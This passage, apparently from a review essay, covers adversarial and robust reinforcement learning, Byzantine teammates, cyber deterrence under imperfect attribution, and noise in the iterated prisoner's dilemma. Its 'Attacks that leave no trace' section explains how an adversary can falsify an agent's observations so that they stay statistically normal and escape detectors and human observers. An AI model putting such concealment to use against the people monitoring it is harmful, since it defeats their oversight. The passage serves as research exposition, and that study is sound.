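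The researchers trained 50 policies for each task. On four tasks that involved walking, hopping or swimming, robots trained against an adversary earned more reward on average than robots trained without one, even when nothing pushed them. Preparing for an attack can therefore maintain or even improve performance when there is no interference, if the adversary provides useful practice. Pinto and colleagues warn that an unreasonably strong adversary can always stop the robot from doing its task.

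Three years later, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, considered an adversary who interferes with the robot's sensors instead of its body. In their *state-adversarial MDP*, the true state doesn't change, but the agent sees a false one that the adversary picks from nearby states. A car might misread its position slightly and drive into a wall. Zhang and colleagues argue that an ordinary POMDP can't describe this, because it gives every observation a fixed probability, whereas the adversary picks whichever observation does the most harm. In their three-state example, the best ordinary policy gets no reward once the adversary misreports the states, while a policy that acts at random still gets some because it ignores the reports.

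Training agents on false observations made them perform far worse on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, both with and without attacks. An ordinary agent scored about 3,168 without an attack and 733 under the strongest one. An agent attacked on half of its training steps scored 174 and 42, and one attacked on every step scored 6 and 4. Zhang and colleagues got much better results by penalising policies in which a small change in the observation produces a large change in the action. Hopper agents trained with this penalty scored above 3,500 without an attack and above 1,200 under the strongest one.

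Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) measured how much worst-case training lowers performance when there is no adversary. In *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, they trained agents on four simulated robots with each of the two objectives. With accurate observations, worst-case training lowered the score by 32% to 72%. They also tested the agents with random noise in the observations and under five deliberate attacks.

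| Robot | Random noise, ordinary training | Random noise, worst-case training | Strongest attack, ordinary training | Strongest attack, worst-case training | Break-even chance of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,923 | 2,058 | 79 | 1,001 | 48% |
| Walker2d | 4,628 | 1,815 | 336 | 1,270 | 75% |
| HalfCheetah | 4,463 | 1,363 | −213 | 1,079 | 71% |
| Ant | 5,329 | 2,026 | −3,107 | 1,648 | 41% |

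The last column applies the response threshold to these scores. On Walker2d, assuming an attack lowers the score by 2,813 points when there is only noise and raises it by 934 points when the attack is real, so worst-case training is worthwhile only if the probability of an attack is above 2,813 ÷ (2,813 + 934), or 75%. These break-even figures are rough because the scores vary a lot between episodes. They would also be much lower if a single successful attack destroyed an expensive robot, a loss that a running total of points doesn't measure. But Li and colleagues note that strong malicious attacks are comparatively rare in practice, and on these scores a designer who expected few attacks should prefer the ordinary agents.

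Much of this loss is avoidable. In the setting analysed, the false observations are too slight to change which action is best, so the same policy is optimal under both objectives. But training fails to find it. The usual methods improve a policy in small steps, each of which should raise the score. The strongest adversary greatly lowers the scores of fragile policies that lie between good ones, so the agent can't cross them in small steps and gets stuck on a policy that is safe but poor. In a simple test problem, training got stuck this way from about a third of the starting policies.

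The researchers then replaced the strongest adversary with one that only tries to change the agent's actions as much as possible, and mixed in some ordinary training. On the four robots, scores rose to between 3,692 and 4,979 under random noise, and also rose under the strongest attack. The supplier's problem is harder because its adversary changes which terms are best. Better training could not give the supplier both the profit from credit and the safety of payment in advance.

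Where ordinary and worst-case performance really do conflict, the designer has to decide how much each matters. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method with an adjustable weight, α, between 0 and 1. The method favours a more cautious policy when its gain in the worst case exceeds roughly α ÷ (1 − α) times its loss in ordinary conditions, so the worst case counts for more when α is below 0.5. For the supplier, payment in advance gains £85 in the worst case and gives up £15 when every payment arrives, so the method favours it whenever α is below 0.85. This is the same 15% break-even point as before, with 1 − α in place of the probability of an attack. However, the designer chooses α, while an agent could estimate a probability from experience.

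### Teammates who may be broken or hostile

An agent that works with others can form such an estimate by watching them. In a *Byzantine failure*, a member of a system may do anything, because it has malfunctioned or because an attacker controls it, and the other members don't know which one has failed. Some earlier methods prepared agents for this by treating all their teammates as hostile. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) object in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* that this makes agents too cautious, since an adversary is unlikely to control every teammate.

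They model the team as a Bayesian game, which is a game whose players don't know what kind of players they face. At the start of each episode, chance assigns every member a hidden type. A member of type 0 carries out the actions that it chose, while an adversary replaces the actions of a member of type 1. Write θ for the full list of types and V(θ) for the team's return when the types are θ. An agent that relies only on its initial beliefs would choose the policy that maximises

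the sum over θ of P(θ) × (the lowest V(θ) that the adversary can cause)

The new method replaces P(θ) with P(θ | history), the agent's belief given everything it has seen so far. Agents therefore no longer have to assume that any particular teammate is a traitor, though they still assume that a traitor would do as much harm as it can.

Suppose an agent initially gives a teammate a 25% chance of being compromised (type 1) rather than loyal (type 0). A loyal teammate follows the plan 90% of the time, because even loyal robots make mistakes, and a compromised one follows it 30% of the time. If the teammate departs from the plan, the products in Bayes' rule are 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.175 for compromised and 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.075 for loyal, so the agent's suspicion rises to 70%. If the teammate follows the plan on the next two occasions, suspicion falls to 44% and then to 21%, slightly below where it began.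 An agent that always assumed hostility would have kept its distance throughout.

Exact updating requires knowing how every teammate behaves under each type. A deployed agent doesn't know this, so the researchers trained a neural network to estimate the belief, using simulations in which they knew the true types. They also proved that, with exact updating, an agent that watches for long enough does at least as well against the worst adversary as one that sticks to its initial beliefs. The proof relies on the belief eventually settling on the truth, so it doesn't cover the first few moves, when a false alarm is most likely.

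The researchers tested the method in a simple matrix game, a grid game where agents gather food together, and a StarCraft battle of four units against three. Against a worst-case adversary, the belief-based agents did about as well as agents that knew the true types. With no adversary, they cooperated as well as ordinary agents. Other tests used teammates that acted at random, noise in one agent's observations, and adversaries that had trained against other methods. Averaged over all the disturbances, the belief-based agents earned 5.81% more than the baselines in the matrix game, 5.88% more in the food game and 25.45% more in StarCraft.

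One of the StarCraft battles shows how failing to detect a compromised teammate can do damage. When the compromised unit advanced, two injured teammates without explicit beliefs behaved as if it were coming to help. They retreated to draw the enemy after them, which exposed a weaker teammate that the enemy destroyed at once. The units with explicit beliefs pulled injured teammates back behind healthy ones and concentrated their fire on one enemy at a time.

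The teammate that acts at random resembles a faulty one, but the agents can assign only two types, and a broken robot and a hostile one both fall under type 1. This does little harm in these games because the only sensible response to either is to stop relying on the teammate. If the agents could also punish it, they would need a third type, just as the supplier needed a wrong account number on its list of causes. The model also assumes a single compromised member whose type stays the same for the whole episode, so it doesn't cover a robot that breaks down halfway through.

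### Attacks that leave no trace

A belief improves only if the attack changes what the agent sees. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, consider an adversary who falsifies an agent's observations while keeping them statistically normal. They measure how far the attack departs from normal with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If P(x) is the probability of a sequence of observations x in normal conditions and Q(x) is its probability under attack, the divergence is

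KL = the sum over x of P(x) × log( P(x) ÷ Q(x) )

It is zero only when P and Q are the same, meaning every sequence of observations is equally likely with or without an attack. Bayes' rule then multiplies the odds of an attack by 1, so an agent that starts by putting the probability of an attack at 1% still puts it at 1% after a million observations.

No other detection method can avoid this problem, because attacked runs produce the same observations as normal runs, at the same rates. A detector that sounds an alarm on 3% of normal runs will also sound on 3% of attacked runs and miss the other 97%. Making it more sensitive raises both alarm rates equally. If half of all runs are under attack, any detector will be right half of the time.

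The researchers illustrate this with a one-step game. The agent starts in state A with probability 1/3 or state B with probability 2/3. It observes the state, picks one of two actions and receives a reward that depends on the state and the action. Its expected return is 1 without an attack, 0 under an ordinary attack and 1/6 under an undetectable one. These returns result if, for example, the right action earns 2 in A and 1/2 in B, and a wrong action earns nothing.

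- **No attack.** The agent always acts correctly and expects 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 1.
- **Detectable attack.** The adversary always reports the wrong state, so the agent always acts wrongly and gets 0. But it now sees A in two thirds of rounds instead of one third. Over 90 rounds, that means about 60 sightings of A where it expected 30.
- **Undetectable attack.** The adversary reports B whenever the state is A, and reports A in half of the rounds when the state is B. The agent sees A in 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 of rounds, exactly as usual. It acts correctly only when the state is B and the report is honest, which happens in 1/3 of rounds, so it expects 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6.

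The adversary does less damage by staying hidden, since the agent keeps a return of 1/6 that an open attack would have taken. We can use the same rewards to calculate how much the agent could lose by guessing wrong about the attack.

| What the agent does | Return without an attack | Return under the undetectable attack |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts the report | 1 | 1/6 |
| Does the opposite of what the report suggests | 0 | 5/6 |
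| Ignores the report and acts as if in A | 2/3 | 2/3 |

An agent that knew about the attack could recover most of its return by doing the opposite of what the reports suggest, but it would get nothing if the reports were genuine. Ignoring the reports is the max–min policy, which gives up a third of the normal return but is completely safe from false reports. The observations never change the agent's belief, so it has to choose among these policies based on how common it thought such attacks were before it started.

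This limit applies only to observations the adversary controls. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that the agent doesn't see its true reward while acting. If it did, it would soon notice that its average had fallen from 1 to 1/6. An independent sensor could also reveal the attack, just as a payment by another route could expose the supplier's wrong account number. The adversary also needs some real randomness in the world, because if the world always started in A, the agent would immediately notice a false report of B.

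The researchers also tested attacks in four simulated control tasks. A detector set to give false alarms on 3% of normal runs caught nearly all of the older kinds of attack but very few of the concealed ones. Ten people who watched videos of two of the tasks also spotted the older attacks easily. They called the concealed attacks suspicious about as often as they called normal runs suspicious, though ten people are too few to show that the two rates are equal. The researchers asked them whether the system was the same as in an introductory video, so a person who noticed a difference may not have suspected an adversary.

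Franzmeyer and colleagues say that attackers want to avoid detection partly because it may trigger "security escalations", but their experiments don't include any. They represent the victim's response by setting the adversary's gain to zero in every run that the detector flags. This shows that a miss delays or prevents a response, but it can't show whether a late response is harsher than an early one. A late response might be harsher because the damage has had longer to build up, or milder because the attack may be over and the victim may see less point in acting. Testing this would require revealing the same attack early to some victims and late to others, while keeping the total damage equal.

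### Retaliation when the culprit is uncertain

The computer worm Stuxnet made centrifuges malfunction at Iran's Natanz nuclear facility for more than a year, while the Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetent engineering or domestic sabotage. European security researchers eventually discovered the worm. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) uses this case to introduce a mathematical model of how such mistakes change the behaviour of attackers and defenders. Deterrence works by threatening retaliation, and the threat is weaker when a defender often can't tell who attacked, or whether anybody did.

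Besides false alarms and misses, the model includes a third error, in which the defender detects a real attack but blames the wrong attacker. In 1998, the United States found intruders in its military computer networks while preparing for possible military action in Iraq. Investigators at first blamed Iraq, because the intrusions appeared to come from Abu Dhabi, and the government sent a strike team there. The intruders were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

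In the first of the game's two stages, at most one of several potential attackers gets a chance to attack and decides whether to take it. In the second, the defender sees a signal, which may be "business as usual" or may point more or less clearly to one of the potential attackers, and decides whether to retaliate and against whom. Retaliation lowers its target's payoff by 1. The defender gains y from retaliating against the guilty party and receives y − 1, which is always a loss, from retaliating against an innocent one.

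The defender should retaliate against a suspect when the probability of guilt exceeds 1 − y. If y is 1/4, for instance, it needs to be more than 75% sure. A potential attacker, for its part, should attack when

its gain from attacking > P(retaliation if it attacks) − P(retaliation if it does not)

The subtraction explains why false alarms encourage real attacks. Suppose a potential attacker faces an 80% chance of retaliation if it attacks and none if it doesn't. The threat then deters any attack worth less than 0.8. If false alarms give it a 30% chance of retaliation even when it doesn't attack, the threat deters only attacks worth less than 0.5, because holding back offers less protection. In the full model, false alarms also make every warning less convincing, so the defender retaliates less often after real attacks. Reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence.

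When a defender can mistake one attacker for another, each attacker's behavior affects the others. If one becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more after every attack and suspects the rest less. The rest then face less retaliation and so attack more. As Wolitzky told MIT News, a country that always retaliates against Russia and China lets North Korea and Iran attack freely. An attacker can also deliberately pose as a country that is already under suspicion. According to American officials, Russian military intelligence attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics through North Korean internet addresses, when North Korea already had a reputation for such attacks.

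Missed attacks also weaken deterrence, but detecting more attacks can make matters worse if the defender can't tell who launched them. Baliga and colleagues show this with a fictional example in which Iran is the defender and Israel and Saudi Arabia are the potential attackers. Each attacker has an opportunity in a third of rounds, and Iran retaliates only if it is more than 75% sure who attacked. At first, Iran misses a third of Israeli attacks. Better sensors then let it detect them all, but the newly detected attacks look Saudi. The table shows the consequences step by step.

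| Step | Israel attacks when it can | Saudi Arabia attacks when it can | Iran's confidence when the signs point to Israel | Iran's confidence when the signs point to Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the improvement | 80% | 50% | 76% | 100% |
| Iran catches every Israeli attack | 80% | 50% | 76% | 38% |
| Saudi Arabia no longer fears retaliation | 80% | 100% | 62% | 56% |
| Israel no longer fears retaliation | 100% | 100% | 67% | 50% |

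In this example, better detection made the "Saudi" signal ambiguous, so Iran stopped acting on it. Saudi Arabia then attacked at every opportunity, which made the "Israeli" signal ambiguous too, and Iran stopped retaliating altogether. Without retaliation to deter attacks, the chance of an attack in any round rose from 43% to 67%, even though misses fell.

Better evidence about who attacked can make an attack more likely, even with only one potential attacker. Suppose American investigators discover a piece of code that only North Korean hackers use. They can now attribute any attack containing the code to North Korea with certainty, but a warning without it looks more like a false alarm than before. In the paper's numerical example, North Korea's probability of attacking rises from 1/4 to 1/3 because the defender is now less willing to act on warnings without the code. This result, like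 the previous one, assumes that attackers know how good the defender's information is. A defender that could improve its information secretly would only benefit.

A defender does better if it can commit in advance to a retaliation policy, but the best policy doesn't call for more retaliation after every signal of an attack. In one example, a defender that can't commit retaliates half the time after either a middling or a strong signal. A defender that can commit retaliates three quarters of the time after a strong signal and never after a middling one. Its firmer response to strong signals deters so many attacks that most of the remaining middling signals are false alarms. *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) studies a related game in which the defender can also signal how capable it is of retaliating, and finds that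 such signals sometimes deter an attack.

None of this is evidence about escalation. In the 2020 model, retaliation ends the game, so the target cannot respond. This also limits the result that giving the defender a more destructive weapon always improves deterrence. The model accounts for the harm of using the weapon on an innocent party, but it leaves out any counterattack and the danger of making such weapons seem normal. Treating the result as advice to threaten more severe retaliation would therefore ignore the main risk.

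In the opinion article *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky warn that hitting back hard after every cyberattack could lead to a catastrophic conflict. This worry is reasonable, but they could not have derived it from their model, which has only one round of retaliation. In the conclusion of their academic paper, they suggest that mistakes might sometimes contain a conflict. Suppose B attacks A, and A wrongly blames C and retaliates. If C can tell that A was responsible, it may strike back, and the fighting spreads. If C can't tell who hit it, it may do nothing, and the misattribution becomes what they call a "firewall against global escalation". They leave this as a question for future research, and answering it would take a game in which every player can both attack and retaliate.

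## Why can one accidental defection start a run of retaliation?

To study whether a mistake about blame can keep a conflict going, game theorists mostly use the *iterated prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which two players can hurt each other repeatedly. In each round, both players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting earns more in the current round whatever the other player does, but two players who keep cooperating earn three times as much as two who keep defecting. A supplier who can send shoddy goods and a customer who can withhold payment face roughly this choice every month.

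Since the same players meet again, each can reward cooperation and punish defection. *Tit-for-tat* does this in the simplest way: it cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. In the 1980s, Robert Axelrod invited people to submit programs for two computer tournaments of this game, and tit-for-tat won both. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) recovered the original code of the second tournament's 63 programs and reran the tournament 25,000 times in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the runs.

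Those tournaments had no accidents. Execution noise adds them by randomly flipping some of the players' moves. When Knight and colleagues flipped just 1% of moves, tit-for-tat fell from 1st place to 28th, and average cooperation fell from 75% to 65%. They admit the comparison is a little unfair, because many entrants would have written more forgiving programs if they had known about the noise. The ranking also depends on the other entrants. *Accident or Intention* (Au and Nau, 2006) reports that tit-for-tat still won when Axelrod reran his first tournament with players misreading 1% of moves.

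### Tit-for-tat against itself

The damage is easiest to see when two tit-for-tat players play each other. The moves below come from *Include noise*, a documentation page for Axelrod-Python, a software library that runs prisoner's dilemma tournaments. Noise flips two moves in ten rounds.

| Round | A plays | B plays | A's points | B's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 3 |
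| 4 | Defect (accident) | Cooperate | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 5 |
| 6 | Defect | Cooperate | 5 | 0 |
| 7 | Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 5 |
| 8 | Defect | Defect (accident) | 1 | 1 |
| 9 and 10 | Defect | Defect | 1 | 1 |

In round 5, B copies A's accidental defection while A copies B's cooperation. From then on they take turns defecting, and only another accident can stop it. If noise turns one of the defections into cooperation, they return to mutual cooperation. In the table, noise instead turns the cooperative move into a defection, and they get stuck in mutual defection.

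The long-run average follows from who copies whom. A's move in round 4 determines what B intends in round 5, which determines what A intends in round 6, and so on. B's move in round 4 starts a second chain that never touches the first. Noise occasionally flips a chain from cooperation to defection, and it is just as likely to flip it back, so in the long run each chain spends half its time on defection. The four possible combinations of moves therefore each fill a quarter of the rounds, and a player's average score is

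(3 + 5 + 0 + 1) ÷ 4 = 2.25

Two players who tossed a coin every round would also average 2.25. A lower error rate delays the decline but doesn't change the eventual average. If noise flips 1% of moves, the expected score falls from 3 to about 2.38 by round 100. At 0.1%, it is still about 2.90 by then, but it continues to fall towards 2.25. *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025) reports a similarly abrupt change between no errors and rare errors in evolving populations. Among players with a fixed response to each of the other's moves, repeated meetings strongly favour cooperation when nobody makes errors, but don't favour it if there are any errors.

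These tit-for-tat players form no belief about intent. They act as if every defection were deliberate, like an agent whose threshold for retaliating is zero, so a long feud can start without anyone mistaking an accident for an attack. The feud also doesn't escalate, because each defection is exactly as severe as the one it answers. The harm adds up only because the exchange goes on. The players in the table move from alternating defections to constant ones because of a second accident, not because they decide to hit harder.

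The same sequence could easily give a more thoughtful player a false belief. In Au and Nau's longer account of their work, *Is it Accidental or Intentional?* (2006), players don't learn that noise has changed their own moves. A would then remember cooperating in round 4 and see B's defection in round 5 as unprovoked, while B would remember that A defected first.

### Three repairs and what they give up

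The oldest fix is to forgive some defections. In *The optimal level of generosity in a selfish, uncertain environment*, Molander (1985) proposed mixing tit-for-tat with unconditional cooperation, a strategy now called *generous tit-for-tat*. A player using it always cooperates after the other player cooperates, and cooperates with probability g after the other player defects. Choosing g is difficult because others can exploit a player that forgives too readily.

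Suppose the other player defects once and then goes back to cooperating. The defection gains 5 − 3 = 2 points. With probability 1 − g, the generous player retaliates in the next round, which costs the defector 3 − 0 = 3 points. Defecting doesn't pay as long as

3 × (1 − g) ≥ 2, which means g ≤ 1/3

Defecting in every round is less tempting. It earns 5g + 1 × (1 − g), or 1 + 4g, which stays below the 3 points from cooperation until g reaches 1/2. The highest safe forgiveness rate for these payoffs is therefore 1/3.

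At that rate, an accident leads on average to two further defections before one player forgives. With 1% noise, two generous players average about 2.97 points a round in the long run, compared with 2.25 for two tit-for-tat players. But a generous player forgives deliberate defections as often as accidental ones, so someone who always defects gets 2.33 points a round from a generous player, and only 1 from tit-for-tat after the first round.

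Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, asked whether selfish learners would find this strategy on their own. In their game, cooperating lowers a player's payoff by c and raises the other player's by b. Defecting saves c but risks losing b, so the same reasoning gives a forgiveness rate of 1 − c/b. They simulated 2,500 players who kept adjusting how often they cooperated after the other player's cooperation and after the other player's defection, always in the direction that raised their own payoff fastest. Forgiveness collapsed at first in every population. When everybody learned at the same speed, the players ended up always defecting. When speeds varied widely, the slow learners were still reciprocating cooperation when forgiveness was lowest, and the population recovered and settled on generous tit-for-tat. Generosity can therefore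 raise a selfish learner's payoff, but only once enough others reciprocate.

*Contrite tit-for-tat*, which Boyd analysed in 1989, makes the player who defected by accident restore cooperation. Both players start in good standing. A player who defects against somebody in good standing loses its own, and regains it by cooperating. Each player defects only when it is in good standing and the other isn't. After A defects by accident, B retaliates once while A cooperates, and then both cooperate again.

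Contrition works only if A notices its accidental defection. Au and Nau consider it less useful in their version of the game, where a player can't tell whether noise changed its own move. Contrition also fails when B misreads a cooperative move as a defection, because A didn't defect and so has nothing to be contrite about.

The third repair, *win-stay, lose-shift* (also called Pavlov), does not depend on who was at fault. The player repeats its last move if that earned 5 or 3 points and switches if it earned 1 or 0. After A's accidental defection, A has earned 5 and defects again, while B has earned 0 and switches to defection. Both now earn 1, so both switch back to cooperation. Pavlov does poorly against a player who always defects. It alternates between cooperating for 0 points and defecting for 1, while the defector averages (5 + 1) ÷ 2 = 3 points, as much as it would have earned from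 mutual cooperation.

| Strategy that A and B both play | Their moves from A's accident onwards (A's move first, C = cooperate, D = defect) | What a constant defector earns per round against it |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | DC, CD, DC, CD and so on | 1 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | As above, but each reply has a 1/3 chance of ending it | 2.33 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | DC, CD, CC | 1 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | DC, DD, CC | 3 |

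Researchers have disagreed most about the last of these, Pavlov. Nowak and Sigmund (1993), in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift*, reported that it did unexpectedly well in simulations of evolving populations, and Kraines and Kraines (1993), in *Learning to cooperate with Pavlov*, concluded that it leads to mutual cooperation with a wide variety of opponents. But Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared all three repairs using tournaments, simulations and theory, and found that Pavlov "is not robust". Generous tit-for-tat did very well against players who had not adapted to noise. Contrite tit-for-tat was even better against players who had adapted, because it restored cooperation quickly and nobody could exploit it. The payoffs in the table partly explain this result. Contrition is the only one of the three repairs that gives nothing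 extra to a constant defector, so it looks like the best choice wherever players can see their own mistakes.

### A program that waits for more evidence

None of these repairs uses what a player knows about its partner. A defection after ten rounds of cooperation looks more like an accident than a defection by a stranger, but generous tit-for-tat forgives both at the same rate. Au and Nau's program, the *Derived Belief Strategy*, takes the partner's past behaviour into account. They took the idea from a British officer's story about the First World War, in which a German soldier apologised for a sudden salvo and the British believed him because his unit had kept the peace until then.

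The program does not calculate the probability that a defection was intended, as a Bayesian player would. It proceeds as follows:

1. **Start with a guess.** The program assumes that the other player is using tit-for-tat.
2. **Learn the other player's rule.** There are four situations, one for each combination of moves in the last round. If the other player has responded to a situation in the same way several times running, the program records that response as a firm rule. Where responses vary, it keeps an estimated probability that gives more weight to recent rounds.
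3. **Treat a departure as possible noise.** When the other player breaks a firm rule, the program marks the rule as violated and starts a count.
4. **Tolerate it for a while.** The program goes on choosing its moves as if the rule still held. If the other player follows the rule the next time the situation comes up, the count returns to zero.
5. **Revise the rule if the departure persists.** Once the count exceeds a limit, which was 4 in the most successful version, the program concludes that the other player has changed and begins to learn new rules.

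In each round, the program searches ahead for the moves that would earn it the most against the player described by its current rules.

Au and Nau explain why a program can't rely on averaging the other player's past behaviour to smooth out accidents. In a game of 200 rounds with 10% noise, there is an 84% chance that two accidents will happen in consecutive rounds, and a 16% chance of three in a row. If the average favours recent rounds, such a cluster can easily look like a deliberate change in behaviour. With the counting rule, noise alone would have to break the same expected pattern five times in a row to cause this mistake, which has a probability of 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000, for any given run of five. The counting rule is slow to respond to a real betrayal, but Au and Nau accept this because in their experience players find it hard to re-establish cooperation once both are defecting.

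Au and Nau entered nine versions of their program in the noisy category of the 2005 Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma competition. The category had 165 programs, 10% noise and games of 200 rounds. Their best version came third with an average of 408.0 points per game, and seven of the nine finished in the top ten. Tit-for-tat came 33rd with 388.2. The top two programs, with 433.8 and 414.1, each led a team whose other members gave up points to help them. Au and Nau calculate that their program would have won if the organisers had limited such teams to fewer than ten members.

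Against opponents outside those teams, the Derived Belief Strategy and its opponent both cooperated in 54% of rounds, compared with 33% for tit-for-tat. A more lenient strategy that retaliates only after two defections in a row reached 55%, so leniency alone produced as much mutual cooperation. But opponents exploited the lenient strategy in 20% of rounds and the Derived Belief Strategy in only 15%, so the benefit of modelling the partner was less exploitation. These results somewhat overstate the program's strength, because Au submitted 18 of the 25 highest-scoring programs and the best version probably met many partners that were ready to cooperate with it.

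A program that can tell noise from lasting change still can't identify the other player's intent. Au and Nau describe a "hypocrite" who plays tit-for-tat most of the time but occasionally defects on purpose. The program keeps mistakenly treating these defections as noise. It also treats every lasting change alike, whether the other player has turned hostile or developed a fault.

### When people can see what their partner intended

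Experimenters can directly test whether people retaliate because they don't know what their partner intended, by revealing the intended move while leaving the accidents in place. Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015), in *It's the thought that counts*, did this with 338 participants at a Harvard laboratory. Each participant played around ten games, with a new partner each time. After every round the game had a 7/8 chance of continuing, so games lasted about eight rounds on average.

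In two of the three conditions, the computer flipped each move with probability 1/8. Participants in one of these saw both their partner's intended move and the actual move, while those in the other saw only the actual move. The third condition had no errors. A player who cooperated always lost 2 points and gave the partner either 3 or 8, depending on the session. The table shows how often people cooperated in their last four games.

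| Benefit to the partner | Errors, intentions hidden | Errors, intentions visible | No errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 32% | 60% | 49% |
| 8 points | 59% | 75% | 78% |

Revealing intentions raised cooperation to about the level of the games without errors, even though moves went wrong just as often as when intentions were hidden. The comparison is imperfect because most of the data for the other two conditions came from an earlier experiment that matched partners differently. But the differences are large, and the researchers cite a survey of such experiments in which the matching method had no effect.

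They then estimated which strategies best fitted people's choices. Strategies that ignored accidental outcomes accounted for 77% of participants when the benefit was 3 points and 69% when it was 8. These figures include people who always defected or always cooperated, and so ignored intentions as well. Without them, a little over half of the participants responded only to their partner's intentions. Similarly, when a partner's intended and actual moves had differed in the previous round, 82% of people's next moves matched the intention.

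A minority of players reacted to accidents, in opposite ways depending on the size of the benefit. With the smaller benefit, about 15% fitted a punitive strategy, counting an accidental defection as a real one and giving no credit for accidental cooperation. Even they waited for two bad rounds in a row before retaliating. With the larger benefit, 19% fitted a tolerant strategy, retaliating only when the partner had both intended to defect and actually done so.

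The punitive players knew that the harm was an accident. Rand and colleagues suggest that they may have disliked falling behind their partner. Alternatively, they may have feared that the partner would expect retaliation and defect first. In that case, a player who has read the situation correctly could still start a feud because they worry about somebody else's misattribution. The experiment can't distinguish the two explanations.

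People who could not see intentions also did not behave like tit-for-tat. When the benefit was 8 points and a partner defected for the first time after unbroken cooperation, they kept cooperating 66% of the time, compared with 42% in games without errors, so they evidently allowed for accidents. With the smaller benefit, they kept cooperating only 29% of the time.

### When people have to guess

Noise can also hide a move without changing it. *Noisy Payoffs in an Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Evans and Sesmero, 2022) gives the example of a farming cooperative whose members can't tell whether a neighbour's poor crop is due to laziness or bad weather. In the paper's experiment, eighty people at Purdue University each played ten games, with a 90% chance of another round after each one. Mutual cooperation earned each player 48 points and mutual defection 25, while a lone defector earned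 60 and the partner 13.

For 36 of the participants, the computer added a separate random amount between −24 and +24 to each player's payoff. These participants saw their own payoff but not their partner's move. A cooperator who received 30 points might have had bad luck with a cooperative partner (48 − 18) or good luck with a defector (13 + 17). The only other clue was whether the partner's payoff was above or below a benchmark that the player had chosen before the game. After each round, participants stated how likely their partner was to have cooperated, and they could earn a little extra for accurate answers. The experiment therefore measured beliefs separately from actions, which few studies of retaliation do.

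People cooperated 68% of the time without noise and 40% of the time with it. The two groups cooperated about equally in the first round, at 57% and 61%, so the gap developed through experience. When a payoff was ambiguous, participants were wrong about their partner's move a third of the time. By the last three games, an estimated 38% of those who faced noise always defected and 15% played tit-for-tat, compared with 4% and 54% of those who didn't.

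Evans and Sesmero attribute the fall in cooperation to these errors of inference. They report each combination of belief and response as a share of all decisions, and dividing these shares gives the rate at which people defected after each belief.

| | Defected after inferring cooperation | Defected after inferring defection |
|---|---|---|
| Without noise | 9% | 86% |
| With noise | 36% | 85% |

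The big change was in how people treated partners they thought had cooperated. They punished suspected defectors at the same rate in both groups. This suggests that noise didn't work mainly by making people punish innocent partners, because most of the additional defections would then have followed a belief that the partner had defected. People also weren't especially suspicious. They inferred cooperation in about 45% of rounds, slightly more often than people actually cooperated, so they must have mistaken defection for cooperation at least as often as the reverse.

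Evans and Sesmero mention two motives that fit this pattern. Some players may have defected because they expected noise to hide it, and others because they feared they would fail to notice a partner's defection. In both cases, players were anticipating inference errors rather than mistakenly accusing a partner. A few false alarms in the early games may also have taught people that cooperation isn't worthwhile. The experiment can't show which explanation is right because it had no group that faced noisy payoffs while seeing the actual moves.

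Rand and colleagues did include such a group, which makes theirs the better evidence on how much retaliation comes from not knowing intent. Hiding intentions raised the defection rate from 40% to 68% with the smaller benefit and from 25% to 41% with the larger one. In both cases, about two fifths of the defections in the hidden condition would disappear if people could see what their partners intended.

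Mistaken retaliation can explain only part of that. With the smaller benefit, 46% of people defected in the first round of a game when intentions were hidden, compared with 25% when they were visible, and nobody can retaliate against a new partner who has not yet moved. In that condition, constant defection is also the only stable outcome for players who care only about their own points, so a person could choose it without misreading anyone. The remaining three fifths of defections happened when intentions were visible. Some came from people who always defected, and others were retaliation for defections that the partner had intended.

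## Does inferring the other player's intent stop the retaliation?

Rand and colleagues could show participants what their partners had meant to do because a computer caused the accidents. Players usually have to infer this from moves that may have gone wrong. Mahadew and Shock built a program that infers the other player's intention using Bayes' rule, and tested whether two such programs can stop an accident from leading to repeated retaliation.

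### Putting intentions into the model

The rival in their tests follows an earlier design from *An analytical model of active inference in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Demekas, Heins and Klein, 2023). In that design, the state of the game is the pair of moves the players have just made. The agent counts how often each state follows each other state and uses the counts to predict the next state. When Demekas and colleagues had two identical copies play each other without accidents, the copies defected at first, then went back and forth between defecting together and cooperating together, and finally settled on cooperation.

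This design has no state for the partner's intentions, so the agent can't distinguish accidental defections from deliberate ones. Suppose a partner always means to cooperate, but noise flips 10% of its moves. The agent correctly learns to expect a defection about one move in ten. A partner who never makes mistakes but deliberately defects 10% of the time would leave the same record, so the agent has to treat the two alike.

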